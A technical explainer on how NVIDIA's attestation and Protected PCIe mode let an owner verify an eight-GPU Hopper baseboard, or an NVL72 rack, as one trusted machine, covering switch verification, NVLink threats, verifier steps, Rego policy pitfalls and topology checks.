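# Attesting an eight-GPU baseboard or NVL72 rack as a single trusted unit

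## What would it mean to trust eight or seventy-two GPUs as one machine?

Attestation lets a computing device prove to a remote party what it is, what firmware it runs and which settings are in force. The device measures its own state, signs the measurements with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and sends them to be checked. NVIDIA introduced attestation for GPUs, the processors that run large AI models, with its Hopper generation, best known for the H100 chip. NVIDIA's early software let a protected environment use only one GPU. Large models need several, often the eight on a single circuit board (a baseboard) or the seventy-two in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack.

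A company that owns a model and rents the hardware to run it usually has the most at stake. It sends the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, in encrypted form, and releases the key only to hardware that proves it can be trusted, because the people who run a rented server can normally read everything on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who or what could read the data: the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines), another tenant, or anyone with physical access.

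One of the models Asad and Grunseid tested has 397 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, so its weights take up roughly 397 gigabytes. A B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, and the H100s examined in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) have 80 each. It therefore takes at least three B200s or five H100s just to hold the weights, and Asad and Grunseid ran the model on eight B200s. An owner running a model this large has to decide whether to trust a group of chips. This is a practical decision, since Meta, Microsoft and Google are all building confidential services on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting the step that turns text into tokens.

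### What the CPU and the GPU each protect

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, which disk and network encryption do not. On the CPU, it protects a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the host and its operator. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key, which an engine in the memory controller uses to encrypt what the virtual machine writes to memory. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine but cannot read its data. NVIDIA's GPU protection requires one of these CPU features.

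A GPU is harder to protect than a network card because the card can handle data that software has already encrypted, while the GPU needs weights and prompts unencrypted in its memory to compute on them. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode (CC mode) therefore restricts access to the GPU itself. Hardware firewalls block the host from the protected part of GPU memory and from most of the chip's control registers, and the GPU encrypts the data it sends over PCIe, the bus that connects it to the CPU. Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window from the host, four bytes at a time. With CC mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what those registers do.

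Everything the GPU reports about itself depends on its on-die root of trust, a part of the chip that outsiders must trust without proof because nothing beneath it can verify it. NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the chip's fuses during manufacture. At power-on, secure boot requires each stage of firmware to carry a valid NVIDIA signature before it runs. Hopper boots the Foundation Security Processor first, then the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip and communicates with the driver, and then a security controller called SEC2.

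With measured boot, the GPU also records a hash (a short fingerprint) of its firmware and selected settings where later software cannot overwrite it. An old firmware version with a known vulnerability may still have a valid signature, so a model owner who wants to know which version is running needs this record as well as the signature check.

The GPU also needs a private channel to the virtual machine. When the NVIDIA driver loads there, it opens a session with the GPU under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the first step as a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if others are listening. The driver and GPU then derive their working keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100, 32 of them for the engines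 that copy data in and out. Data passes through the bounce buffer, a shared area of memory that the host can see but that holds only ciphertext. The cipher also reveals tampering, and a message counter at each end makes replayed messages fail.

Gu and colleagues found that the session encrypts the contents of the command channel between driver and GPU, but not the queue pointers and headers. A hostile host can watch those, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing them. NVIDIA's design does not try to defend against denial of service, which the operator can always cause by cutting the power, or against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe it.

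### How one GPU proves itself

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An attester produces evidence, a verifier checks the evidence against reference values and issues a result, and a relying party acts on the result. Here the GPU is the attester and the model owner is the relying party. For a single Hopper GPU, the procedure runs as follows.

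1. The verifying software generates a nonce, a fresh random number, and asks the driver for a report. The GPU includes the nonce in what it signs, so nobody can pass off a report recorded last week. A developer's outline on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, starts at this point too.
2. The GPU returns its evidence: 64 measurement records, plus a block that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware. It signs with an attestation key that it derives by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its early firmware. Change that firmware and the key changes with it.
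3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key, through the device's identity, up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It substitutes its own stored copy of the root, since the driver supplies part of the chain and a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks NVIDIA's online revocation service whether any certificate has been withdrawn.
4. The verifier fetches the reference measurements, the values that genuine software should produce, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). There is one manifest for the driver and another for the VBIOS. The verifier checks the signatures on the manifests and then compares the measurements. A single mismatch is enough for it to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state.
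5. The verifier issues a result. It can run inside the confidential virtual machine, or the owner can use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which, as NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview* explains, takes in the evidence and returns a signed result. After a pass, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its ready state. Until then the GPU runs no programs.
6. The relying party compares the result with its own policy and releases the key, or doesn't.

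For that last step, the owner needs evidence from the CPU as well as the GPU's report. The report covers the GPU's firmware and driver but not the rest of the software in the virtual machine, which will handle the decrypted weights and controls the ready switch. Intel therefore describes using two independent verifiers, its own Trust Authority service and NRAS for the GPU.

A working draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA would put all of this into one document. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, define a result for Microsoft's Azure cloud with separate sections for the CPU, the virtual machine and each GPU. The result also includes a temporary public key. The model owner encrypts its secret to that key so that only the machine that passed can open it. The owner sends the secret only if every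 component passes.

The result can reach the owner in two ways. In what the IETF calls the passport model, the machine gets its result from the verifier and presents it to the owner. In the background-check model, the owner receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. The owner may have a broker handle the exchange. NVIDIA's instructions for confidential containers use a broker called Trustee, which runs somewhere the owner already trusts. Trustee sends evidence to NRAS by default and releases secrets according to the owner's policies.

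NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and, by default, evaluates the evidence. An owner who runs the verifier locally takes over that evaluation but still depends on NVIDIA for the rest.

### What is on a baseboard and in a rack

The smaller of the two units is the HGX H100 baseboard. It carries eight H100 GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, which route traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. NVIDIA says that every GPU connects to all four switches and can exchange data with any other at 900 gigabytes per second, more than 14 times the speed of the older PCIe connection NVIDIA compares it with. Each GPU also has its own PCIe connection to the server's CPUs, which sit on a separate motherboard. The baseboard is therefore part of one server, and a single confidential virtual machine can take all twelve chips, as it does in Hopper's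 Protected PCIe mode. ServeTheHome's *Ingrasys Shows Big NVIDIA NVLink Switch Chips Change to the HGX B200* reported from a 2024 trade show that the Blackwell board has two switch chips instead of four.

An NVL72 rack contains many servers. The user guide from NVIDIA (2025) for the DGX GB200, its own Blackwell version, gives the counts:

| Part of the rack | Trays | In each tray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
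| Blackwell GPUs | 18 compute trays | 4 | 72 |
| Grace CPUs | 18 compute trays | 2 | 36 |
| NVSwitch chips | 9 switch trays | 2 | 18 |

Each switch chip has 72 NVLink ports, which makes 144 per tray and 1,296 in the rack. The 72 GPUs have 18 ports each, also 1,296 in total, which is enough for one link from every GPU to every switch chip. The links run through copper cable cartridges at the back of the rack, and the trays plug into these cartridges.

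For attestation, the division into trays matters more than the number of chips. Each of the rack's eighteen compute trays runs its own operating system, whereas the baseboard's server runs only one, and no single virtual machine in the rack holds all the GPUs. Each switch tray is also a small computer, with a management controller, an operating system, the software that controls the NVLink network, and a processor with its own root of trust. On the Hopper baseboard, the virtual machine can take over the switch chips along with the GPUs, but the rack's switches belong to separate computers that somebody else may administer.

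NVIDIA's guide says NVLink makes the 72 GPUs "act as one", which fairly describes how they share memory and work. This doesn't show that they can be trusted as one machine, and NVIDIA presents a later product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as its first rack-scale system for confidential computing.

### Three claims inside "one trusted unit"

The IETF has a term for equipment of this kind. A composite device is one whose trustworthiness depends on appraising all of its parts, and the standard's example is a large router with several slots. Each slot produces evidence about itself. A main slot, the lead attester, gathers the evidence, adds its own about the layout of the whole, and sends everything to the verifier. A baseboard or a rack fits the definition well enough, but an owner who wants to treat one as a single trusted unit is relying on three separate claims:

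- Every device in the unit is genuine and correctly configured.
- All of the devices belong to the same machine.
- No unverified device can read or alter the traffic between them.

Repeating the single-GPU procedure for every chip supports only the claim that the devices are genuine. Eight valid reports could come from eight real H100s spread over two servers, or from GPUs that have never communicated with each other. The layout evidence from the IETF's lead attester is meant to show whether the parts belong together, and Kostal and colleagues reserve a field in their result for the same purpose. The field records, as true, false or unknown, whether all the components are "provably bound to each other".

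Trusting eight GPUs as one machine also requires protecting the traffic between them. Eight genuine GPUs on one board could still send data through a switch with altered firmware, which could copy or change any unencrypted data. This problem hardly arises with one GPU, because data can leave only through the PCIe connection, which the SPDM session protects. Kostal and colleagues allow for several GPUs in a virtual machine, but their trust model disallows sharing confidential data between GPUs over NVLink. GPUs running a model split eight ways share such data constantly while generating text, so the owner of the 397-billion-parameter model could not rely on that trust model and would need separate evidence about the links and switches.

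## Why must the switches be verified along with the GPUs?

In Protected PCIe mode (PPCIe), the GPUs on a Hopper baseboard send each other unencrypted data through the four NVSwitch chips. Valid reports from all eight GPUs would not reveal a compromised switch, so the owner has to verify the switches too. NVIDIA could have avoided this requirement by encrypting the traffic, but that would have been slow on Hopper.

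### Encrypting every transfer or trusting the path

NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier*, the guide to the software that checks a baseboard, starts from the stricter assumption that NVLink and the switches are untrusted. Under that assumption, the sending GPU's copy engines, which move data in and out of its memory, must encrypt data before it leaves, and the receiving GPU's copy engines must decrypt it.

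Gu and colleagues explain that this would require separate keys for each pair of GPUs, and eight GPUs make 28 pairs. Normally one GPU can read another's memory directly over NVLink, but here GPUs can't access each other's protected memory. The sender has to encrypt the data and write it to a small unprotected area that the other GPUs can reach. The receiver copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

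This extra work adds up quickly when GPUs share a model. Often each GPU computes part of every layer, and the group then sums the partial results in an operation called an all-reduce. In the common ring version, each GPU repeatedly passes a piece of the data to its neighbor. This takes four steps with three GPUs and fourteen with eight, and each step would need encryption at one end and decryption at the other.

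In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much encryption slows training on four GPUs. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, and the GPUs combined their gradients, the corrections computed at each step. Encrypting every exchange made a step take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model. Sending fewer, larger batches of gradients cut the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times.

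These are probably best read as estimates. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) note that the only earlier paper they found on several Hopper GPUs, apparently this one, used emulated drivers.

NVIDIA's first confidential-computing software for Hopper did not need to verify the switches because it did not support NVLink. In the forum thread *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, NVIDIA told a developer that one confidential virtual machine could hold several GPUs, but that they would work independently. This works for running a copy of a small model on each of eight GPUs, but not for splitting one large model across them.

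PPCIe makes the split practical because, in NVIDIA's words, it "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data", so GPUs send plaintext to each other and the copy engines no longer have to encrypt it. Data crossing PCIe stays encrypted because the mode still treats PCIe as untrusted. To justify the added trust the owner must place in NVLink, NVIDIA's attestation for the mode covers the measurements and settings of both the switches and the GPUs, and checks how the devices are connected.

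### Following one tensor across the board

A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the encoded form of a user's prompt. Suppose a tensor moves from the confidential virtual machine's memory to GPU 0, which processes it and sends the result to GPU 5.

| Where the data is | Form | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory | Encrypted | The CPU's key for that virtual machine |
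| The bounce buffer | Encrypted | A session key that the driver shares with GPU 0 |
| PCIe, on the way to GPU 0 | Encrypted | The same session key |
| GPU 0's memory | Plaintext | The GPU's firewalls and the chip package |
| NVLink, from GPU 0 to a switch | Plaintext | Physical security only |
| Inside the switch | Plaintext | The switch's firmware and settings |
| NVLink, from the switch to GPU 5 | Plaintext | Physical security only |
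| GPU 5's memory | Plaintext | The GPU's firewalls and the chip package |

Software on the CPU encrypts the tensor for GPU 0 and attaches an authentication tag, a short code computed from the ciphertext and the key. GPU 0's copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks the tag and decrypts the tensor into protected memory. GPU 0 then multiplies the tensor by its share of the weights and sends the result through a switch to GPU 5. If GPU 5 later returns a result to the CPU, it encrypts the result before sending it over PCIe.

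If someone alters the tensor in transit over PCIe, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Data on NVLink has no such tag, so if a switch changed a few of the numbers, GPU 5 could not detect the change cryptographically and would compute with the wrong values. A compromised switch could therefore corrupt a model's answers without changing its weights.

A compromised switch could expose the data that GPUs exchange, which is mostly partial results when they run a model and gradients when they train one. Partial results depend on users' prompts and gradients on the training data, so a company handling medical records might worry about a compromised switch even more than the model's owner would. The switch would not necessarily see the weights, because each GPU has its own PCIe connection through which the owner can load its share in encrypted form. However, software that loads the weights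 onto one GPU and copies them to the rest over NVLink would expose them too.

### The restrictions and the reasons for them

PPCIe works only if a single confidential virtual machine takes all eight GPUs and all four switches because, as NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains, PPCIe "claims exclusive use of the NVSwitches". If two customers shared the switches, one customer's plaintext would pass through chips that the other was also using, and only the switches' settings would keep them apart. The rule can be expensive, since the owner of the 397-billion-parameter model, which needs at least five H100s, has to rent eight.

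NVIDIA also requires a server's GPUs to be either all in CC mode or all in PPCIe mode. In CC mode, each GPU can be assigned to a different virtual machine, so one baseboard can serve up to eight customers, none of whom uses NVLink. The modes cannot be mixed because a PPCIe customer needs exclusive use of the switches. A GPU left in CC mode for another customer would still be linked to switches carrying the PPCIe customer's plaintext. The two modes are separate settings, and in Lenovo Press's setup instructions, administrators turn PPCIe off on every device before turning CC mode on.

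Only air-cooled HGX Hopper systems qualify. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) and Nertney and Mandakolathur both state this limit without giving a reason. Cooling has no obvious bearing on who can read NVLink traffic, so the air-cooling requirement may just reflect which systems NVIDIA has tested. The restriction to Hopper is easier to explain, since *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another NVIDIA forum thread, confirms that Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink itself.

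The release notes add several limits on software:

- GPUs can send data directly to each other over NVLink but not over PCIe. NVIDIA doesn't explain this, but PCIe is untrusted, and the session keys that protect it connect each GPU to the driver, not to another GPU.
- NCCL, NVIDIA's own library for communication between GPUs, is the only one that NVIDIA supports in this mode.
- Performance-profiling tools don't work. In CC mode, NVIDIA turns off the hardware counters these tools read because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing, and the same concern probably applies here.
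- The PCIe encryption keys can't be changed while the virtual machine is running.

The fixed keys are both a security weakness and an inconvenience. The cipher needs a different 96-bit number for every message under the same key, and NVIDIA's software can normally replace a key before those numbers run out. In PPCIe it can't, so if the numbers run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with superuser access could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key. To get new keys, the owner has to shut down the virtual machine and start another, which has to attest the board again.

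### What the mode costs in speed

Plaintext NVLink adds much less overhead than the encrypted exchanges that Lee and colleagues studied, but PPCIe still slows a server down. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells AI services that run on confidential hardware. They tested a server with eight H200s, a later Hopper GPU, with the full confidential setup on and off. That setup included Intel's protection for the virtual machine.

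Throughput fell by 18.0% when training all the weights of Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, and by 32.3% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA involves less computation per step but much of the same coordination, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. For running models, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on a fully loaded Hopper server. The training figures come from one run in each mode, so small differences between them may not mean much.

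This means training took about 1.2 to 1.5 times as long with protection on. Lee and colleagues' best result for GPT-2-XL with encrypted exchanges was 3.03 times as long, on half as many GPUs. The models and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is wide enough to show why NVIDIA chose plaintext.

This NVLink traffic isn't encrypted, so encryption doesn't explain the remaining slowdown. Large NVLink transfers kept 94% of their normal bandwidth, while each small exchange took an extra 9 to 13 microseconds. Verma and Drean found a similar delay on Blackwell, which does encrypt NVLink, and concluded that it comes from work the GPU's firmware does before each exchange. They couldn't identify that work because NVIDIA's firmware is closed. Communication with the CPU adds more delay. On Hopper, starting a piece of GPU work and waiting for it to finish took about 2.6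 times as long as usual.

A trusted switch could in principle make up some of this. NVSwitch chips can add up partial results so the GPUs don't have to pass them around a ring, but a switch can only do arithmetic on data it can read. Verma and Drean count in-switch addition as an advantage of Hopper, where the switch is trusted. However, the feature relies on NVLink multicast, and NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the multicast driver functions as unsupported in PPCIe. Programs that call those functions directly can't use the feature, even if the owner trusts the switch.

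### Could someone tap the links?

Verifying the switches gives the owner a reason to trust their firmware and settings, but the copper between the chips has no firmware to measure. A probe that only listened to an NVLink trace would not change any device's measurements, so all twelve reports would still be valid. The operator's staff are best placed to attach such a probe, and the owner may be using confidential computing to guard against them.

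In a thread on NVIDIA's forum called *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a developer asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. The respondent answered "That is correct" but listed three practical difficulties. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to get an analyzer that can decode it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert the probe. The probe might also disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the user might notice. The respondent called the mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

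The argument that the board is hard to modify seems the strongest. Memory modules and PCIe cards plug into sockets, so an attacker can fit a device between the card or module and its socket. Reaching a trace on a crowded, high-speed board takes more skill and risks ruining a very expensive machine. This probably rules out a technician with a few spare minutes, but not an operator who owns the server and can take it offline for a month.

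The scarcity of analyzers is weaker protection because it depends on the market and can disappear without any change to the GPU. Citing WireTap and Battering RAM, two physical attacks on confidential computing, the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) argues that leaving physical attacks out of the threat model made sense when spying on a bus took million-dollar equipment, but that graduate students can now build a working interposer, a device that sits on the connection, on a small budget. Those attacks targeted memory buses, which are easier to reach than NVLink, so they don't show that anyone can tap a baseboard today, but they do show that assumptions about the cost of equipment can fail quickly.

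An owner also can't count on noticing a tap. A carefully made one might cause no errors, and a remote customer would find it hard to tell whether a slight slowdown came from a tap or an ordinary fault.

NVIDIA's published threat model is unclear about NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and give interposers on PCIe and memory as examples. They don't say whether an NVLink tap is one of these or one of the sophisticated attacks that NVIDIA excludes. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, treat anyone who can intercept traffic at the switches or along the links as able to read it and tamper with it.

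The forum reply therefore reasonably explains why an attack would be difficult, but it gives the owner nothing to verify. PPCIe suits an owner who mainly fears a compromised host or a curious administrator, but not one who expects the operator itself to mount a well-funded attack on the hardware.

### Where the mode runs in 2026

NVIDIA announced general availability of PPCIe for eight-GPU H100 and H200 systems with version 570 of its driver. NVIDIA supports the mode on two hypervisors, the open-source KVM and Microsoft's Azure Hyper-V.

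Companies that run software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs, can use PPCIe mode through NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers. The *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 list PPCIe on the H100 and the H200. The architecture uses Kubernetes to manage containers across many servers and Kata Containers to run them inside virtual machines. Support for Red Hat's OpenShift is still a preview.

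It is harder to establish which clouds offer the mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Azure and Google Cloud were the only providers with confidential H100s in production in September 2025, but that includes single-GPU offerings. Google Cloud has since documented a PPCIe type in its attestation interface, with fields for reports from eight Hopper GPUs and four switches. Google has therefore prepared its software to handle such evidence, but this doesn't establish that customers can rent the whole baseboard as one confidential virtual machine. Nor does support in Azure's hypervisor establish that Azure sells such a product. Smaller providers use confidential Hopper servers with several GPUs. Verma and Drean report a year of measurements on such servers with partners, including work with Meta on running its Llama models.

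Setting up a server can still be difficult. In January 2026 a user posted *Only 4/8 GPUs can be initialized with AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA PPCIe* on NVIDIA's forum, about a server with eight H20s, another Hopper model. The user had passed all eight GPUs and four switches to one virtual machine, but the driver could start only four of the GPUs. For those four, NVIDIA's status tool showed the multi-GPU mode as "Protected PCIe" and the CC state as "OFF". An administrator who checked only the CC state could conclude that the server had no protection.

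## How does NVIDIA's verifier check a baseboard, step by step?

NVIDIA's PPCIE Verifier is a command-line program that checks a Hopper baseboard in PPCIe mode from inside the confidential virtual machine. It runs the single-GPU procedure on each of the eight GPUs and a slightly shorter procedure on the four switches, then tests whether the twelve devices connect to each other as expected. If everything passes, it sets the GPUs to their ready state, which requires administrator rights.

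### The order of the checks

Whoever runs the program first chooses between local verification and NRAS. The program then works through a sequence that NVIDIA's *Architecture* page divides into sixteen steps. The main ones are:

| Step | What the program reads | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| Count the devices | The GPUs and switches in the virtual machine | NVIDIA describes only a count, but supports only eight GPUs with four switches |
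| Pre-check each GPU | Its confidential-computing settings | The settings for PPCIe mode |
| Pre-check each switch | Its confidential-computing settings | The settings for PPCIe mode |
| Attest the GPUs | Eight signed reports and their certificates | The nonce, NVIDIA's root certificate, revocation records, and the driver and VBIOS manifests |
| Attest the switches | Four signed reports and their certificates | The nonce, NVIDIA's root certificate, revocation records and the switch BIOS manifest |
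| Apply the policy | The findings from each attestation | The values that the policy requires |
| Check the topology | The identifiers that GPUs and switches report for each other | The expected layout |
| Set the ready state | The results so far | Nothing further; the program changes a setting on each GPU |

The pre-checks catch mistakes in how an administrator set up the server. They have to read the multi-GPU mode because a test of the CC state alone would reject a correctly configured GPU, as the H20 server showed. They run before the program has collected any signed evidence, so they can't prove the mode to anybody outside the virtual machine.

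The program collects the evidence with NVIDIA's Attestation SDK, a software library. The SDK reads GPU reports through NVML, NVIDIA's management library for GPUs, and switch reports through NSCQ, the equivalent for switches. According to NVIDIA's release notes for NRAS, each piece of evidence holds an SPDM request and the device's response. The request contains the nonce, and the device's signature covers both messages, so an attacker can't attach an old response to a new request.

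The program attests the GPUs, then the switches, and then checks the topology, starting each step only if the previous one passed. This order makes sense because the topology check compares identifiers that the devices report, which is useful only after the verifier has confirmed that the identifiers came from genuine devices.

### What the verifier records about each device

The verifier turns each report into a set of claims, which are named findings such as "the nonce matched". In the current version of the format, 3.0, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines 31 claims for each GPU, and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* defines 23 for each switch. These are the main ones:

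| Subject | Claims for a GPU | Claims for a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Valid, expired, revoked or invalid, with the expiry date | The same |
| Revocation status | Good, revoked or unknown, with the reason for any revocation | The same |
| Nonce | Whether the report contains the right one | The same |
| Signature | Whether the signature on the report is valid | The same |
| Measurements | Whether they match the driver and VBIOS manifests | Whether they match the BIOS manifest |
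| Versions | Driver and VBIOS | BIOS |
| Boot and debugging | Whether secure boot is on and debugging is off | The same |
| Identity | Hardware model and a unique identifier | The same |
| Connections | The switches it connects to | Its own connection identifier and the GPUs it connects to |
| PPCIe mode | No claim | No claim |

One of the certificate claims concerns the firmware identifier, which must be the same in the device's certificate and its report. The attestation key depends on the GPU's early firmware, so a certificate for a key that belonged to different firmware would fail this test even with a valid NVIDIA signature.

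The verifier uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to ask an issuer about a certificate's status, to check whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. The request includes a nonce, separate from the one sent to the GPU, so that someone who controls the network can't record a "good" response and replay it after NVIDIA revokes the certificate. The claims therefore show the certificate's reported status, whether the response's nonce matched, and whether its signature was valid.

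To check the measurements, the verifier needs the right manifests for each device. NVIDIA's online catalog has separate entries for GPU driver, GPU VBIOS and switch BIOS versions. An IETF wiki page lists some of the entry names, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, which identifies the manifest for driver version 535.104.05 on the H100's GH100 chip. A full board needs 20 comparisons, two for each of the eight GPUs and one for each of the four switches. The verifier may need only three different manifests, because the GPUs share one driver and will often run the same VBIOS.

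The driver and VBIOS manifests both supply expected values for the GPU's numbered measurement records. One claim confirms that no record has an active value in both manifests. If one did, the verifier would have two expected values for it.

The manifests also have certificates, which can expire. In the sample claims in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, the GPU and switch certificates are valid until the end of 9999, but those for the driver and VBIOS manifests expire in 2027, and the one for the switch BIOS manifest expired on May 20, 2026. An unchanged board could therefore start failing verification when a manifest's certificate expires, unless NVIDIA signs the manifest again or the operator moves to newer firmware.

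A switch has no driver manifest, but it needs a driver and Fabric Manager, the NVIDIA program that sets up the NVLink network. Both run in the virtual machine, so an owner has to use the CPU's evidence about the virtual machine, not the switch's report, to check that nobody has altered them.

The lack of a claim for the mode is more awkward, because NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* includes "All GPUs are running in PPCIE mode" among the things the process ensures, but an owner who receives only the claims can't look the mode up. The measurements cover selected settings, so a different mode may well produce a mismatch. But the claims combine all of a device's measurements into a single success or failure, so the owner can't see which setting a particular measurement confirmed.

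### How the policy turns claims into a decision

A policy sets the rules for which claims are acceptable. NVIDIA's policies are written in Rego, an open-source policy language. The SDK gives the policy a list with one entry for each device. The policy must contain a rule called `nv_match`, and attestation fails unless that rule evaluates to true.

NVIDIA describes the PPCIE Verifier's built-in policy files as "not configurable", but its *Quick Start Guide* for version 2 lists an option for supplying a Rego file. The guide doesn't explain whether that file replaces the built-in rules or adds to them. An owner is probably safest treating the built-in policy as a fixed minimum and applying any stricter rules to the signed results before releasing a key. For example, the owner could check the version number in the claims and reject old drivers with known flaws.

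Writing such rules takes some care, as one of NVIDIA's own examples shows. *Configuring attestation* includes a short policy that is supposed to accept only GPUs whose measurements match. Its test for the measurements is this line:

`result.measres`

The `measres` claim is either "success" or "fail". In Rego, a condition like this one fails only if its value is false or missing, so the string "fail" passes. On its own, the policy would accept a GPU whose measurements did not match. The owner should write `result.measres == "success"` instead.

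The same example checks every device in the list but doesn't check how many there are. It would accept seven GPUs instead of eight, or even an empty list, because Rego treats a condition on every member of an empty list as true. A policy for a baseboard should also count the GPUs and switches. It needs different conditions for each type of device, since the example requires every entry to be a GPU and would reject a valid switch.

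NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which suspends it without permanently revoking it. NVIDIA's `nvattest` tool rejects a held certificate by default, but whoever runs the tool can choose to continue, in which case the claims include a warning. An owner who has someone else run the tool may want a rule that rejects any result with this warning.

### How the topology check works

By this point the verifier has twelve valid reports, but they could have come from devices on different boards. The topology check looks for signs of this by comparing the connections that the devices report.

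The check uses identifiers that NVIDIA calls physical data interfaces, or PDIs. Each GPU reports the PDIs of the switches it connects to. Each switch reports its own PDI and those of the GPUs it connects to. NVIDIA's documentation describes these fields and says that the devices must match "the expected configuration", but leaves the exact rule to the program's source code. On a Hopper baseboard, where every GPU connects to all four switches, the reports should agree in these ways:

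- Every GPU lists the same four switches.
- Those four identifiers are the ones that the switches report as their own.
- Every switch lists the same eight GPUs.

Suppose the switches on the owner's board are A, B, C and D, and the operator substitutes reports from switches E, F, G and H on another board. Those switches are genuine, run approved firmware and return the right nonce, so they pass attestation. But all eight GPUs list A, B, C and D, so the identifiers don't match. The same comparison would detect a single GPU from the other board, because it would list E, F, G and H, unlike the other seven.

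A switch's claims include its own PDI, so anyone can look for it in the GPUs' lists. A GPU's claims include a general unique identifier but not its own PDI. Someone working only from the claims can therefore confirm that each switch lists eight GPUs and that the four lists agree, but may not be able to match each entry to a particular GPU.

The expected layout may also depend on the GPU model. In December 2024 NVIDIA fixed the topology check for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA's *Releases* page mentions "topology check issues" without explaining them, but a check that worked for the H100 but not the H800 presumably relied on a connection detail that differs between them.

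For a remote owner, the bigger difficulty is that neither set of claims includes the result of the topology check. The PPCIE Verifier computes and displays it inside the virtual machine. This is true even when NRAS has verified all the devices, because NRAS signs its findings about each device before the comparison takes place. The owner can either trust the verifier's comparison or repeat it using the PDIs. Repeating it requires version 3.0 of the claims, in which NVIDIA marks the PDI fields as optional. A match still depends on what the devices report about their neighbors, which is weaker than cryptographic proof that they form one machine.

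### Setting the ready state

Once the program has worked out the overall result, it sets the GPUs' ready state, and they can start accepting work. The administrator doesn't have to do anything else.

NVIDIA's general attestation tools leave this step to the user. NVIDIA warns in its guide to the new SDK that a GPU "is not automatically marked Ready after attestation". The user, or whatever software manages the server, has to look at the result and then run a command:

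`sudo nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`

Any administrator in the virtual machine can run this command, so a GPU in the ready state may not have passed attestation. The setting helps prevent an honest setup from using a GPU too early, but a remote owner shouldn't treat it as evidence that the GPU passed.

The automatic step in the PPCIE Verifier also lets the GPUs become ready before the owner has seen any results. This does little harm if the owner withholds the key to the model's weights. The GPUs could run other programs, but the model would stay encrypted until the owner checks the results and releases the key.

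### NVIDIA's sample run

NVIDIA's example page shows the output of a successful run on a server with H100s. The command runs with administrator rights and selects a verification method. The program first reports finding eight GPUs and four switches.

The program then generates a nonce that begins with f8a6160c. The nonce has 64 hexadecimal digits, or 256 bits, so the chance of generating the same one twice is negligible. The program fetches information from GPUs 0 through 7 in order and reports that it has all the GPU evidence. It attests the eight GPUs as a batch and prints one overall result, "True".

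Next the program generates another nonce, beginning with 16830ece, and collects evidence from the four switches. The output identifies each switch with a code that starts with SWX. The switches also pass as a batch, and the program reports that it has set the GPUs to the ready state.

The run ends with a table that marks five stages as "SUCCESS": GPU pre-checks, switch pre-checks, GPU attestation, switch attestation and topology checks. The pre-checks and topology checks appear only in this table, so the output doesn't show which identifiers the program compared. More detail is available only in two log files, one from the verifier and one from the SDK. The SDK's log contains the claims.

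The eight GPUs share one nonce and the four switches share another. Each nonce shows that the reports in its batch are fresh. The two nonces are unrelated, so they don't link the GPUs to the switches, and in this run only the topology check does.

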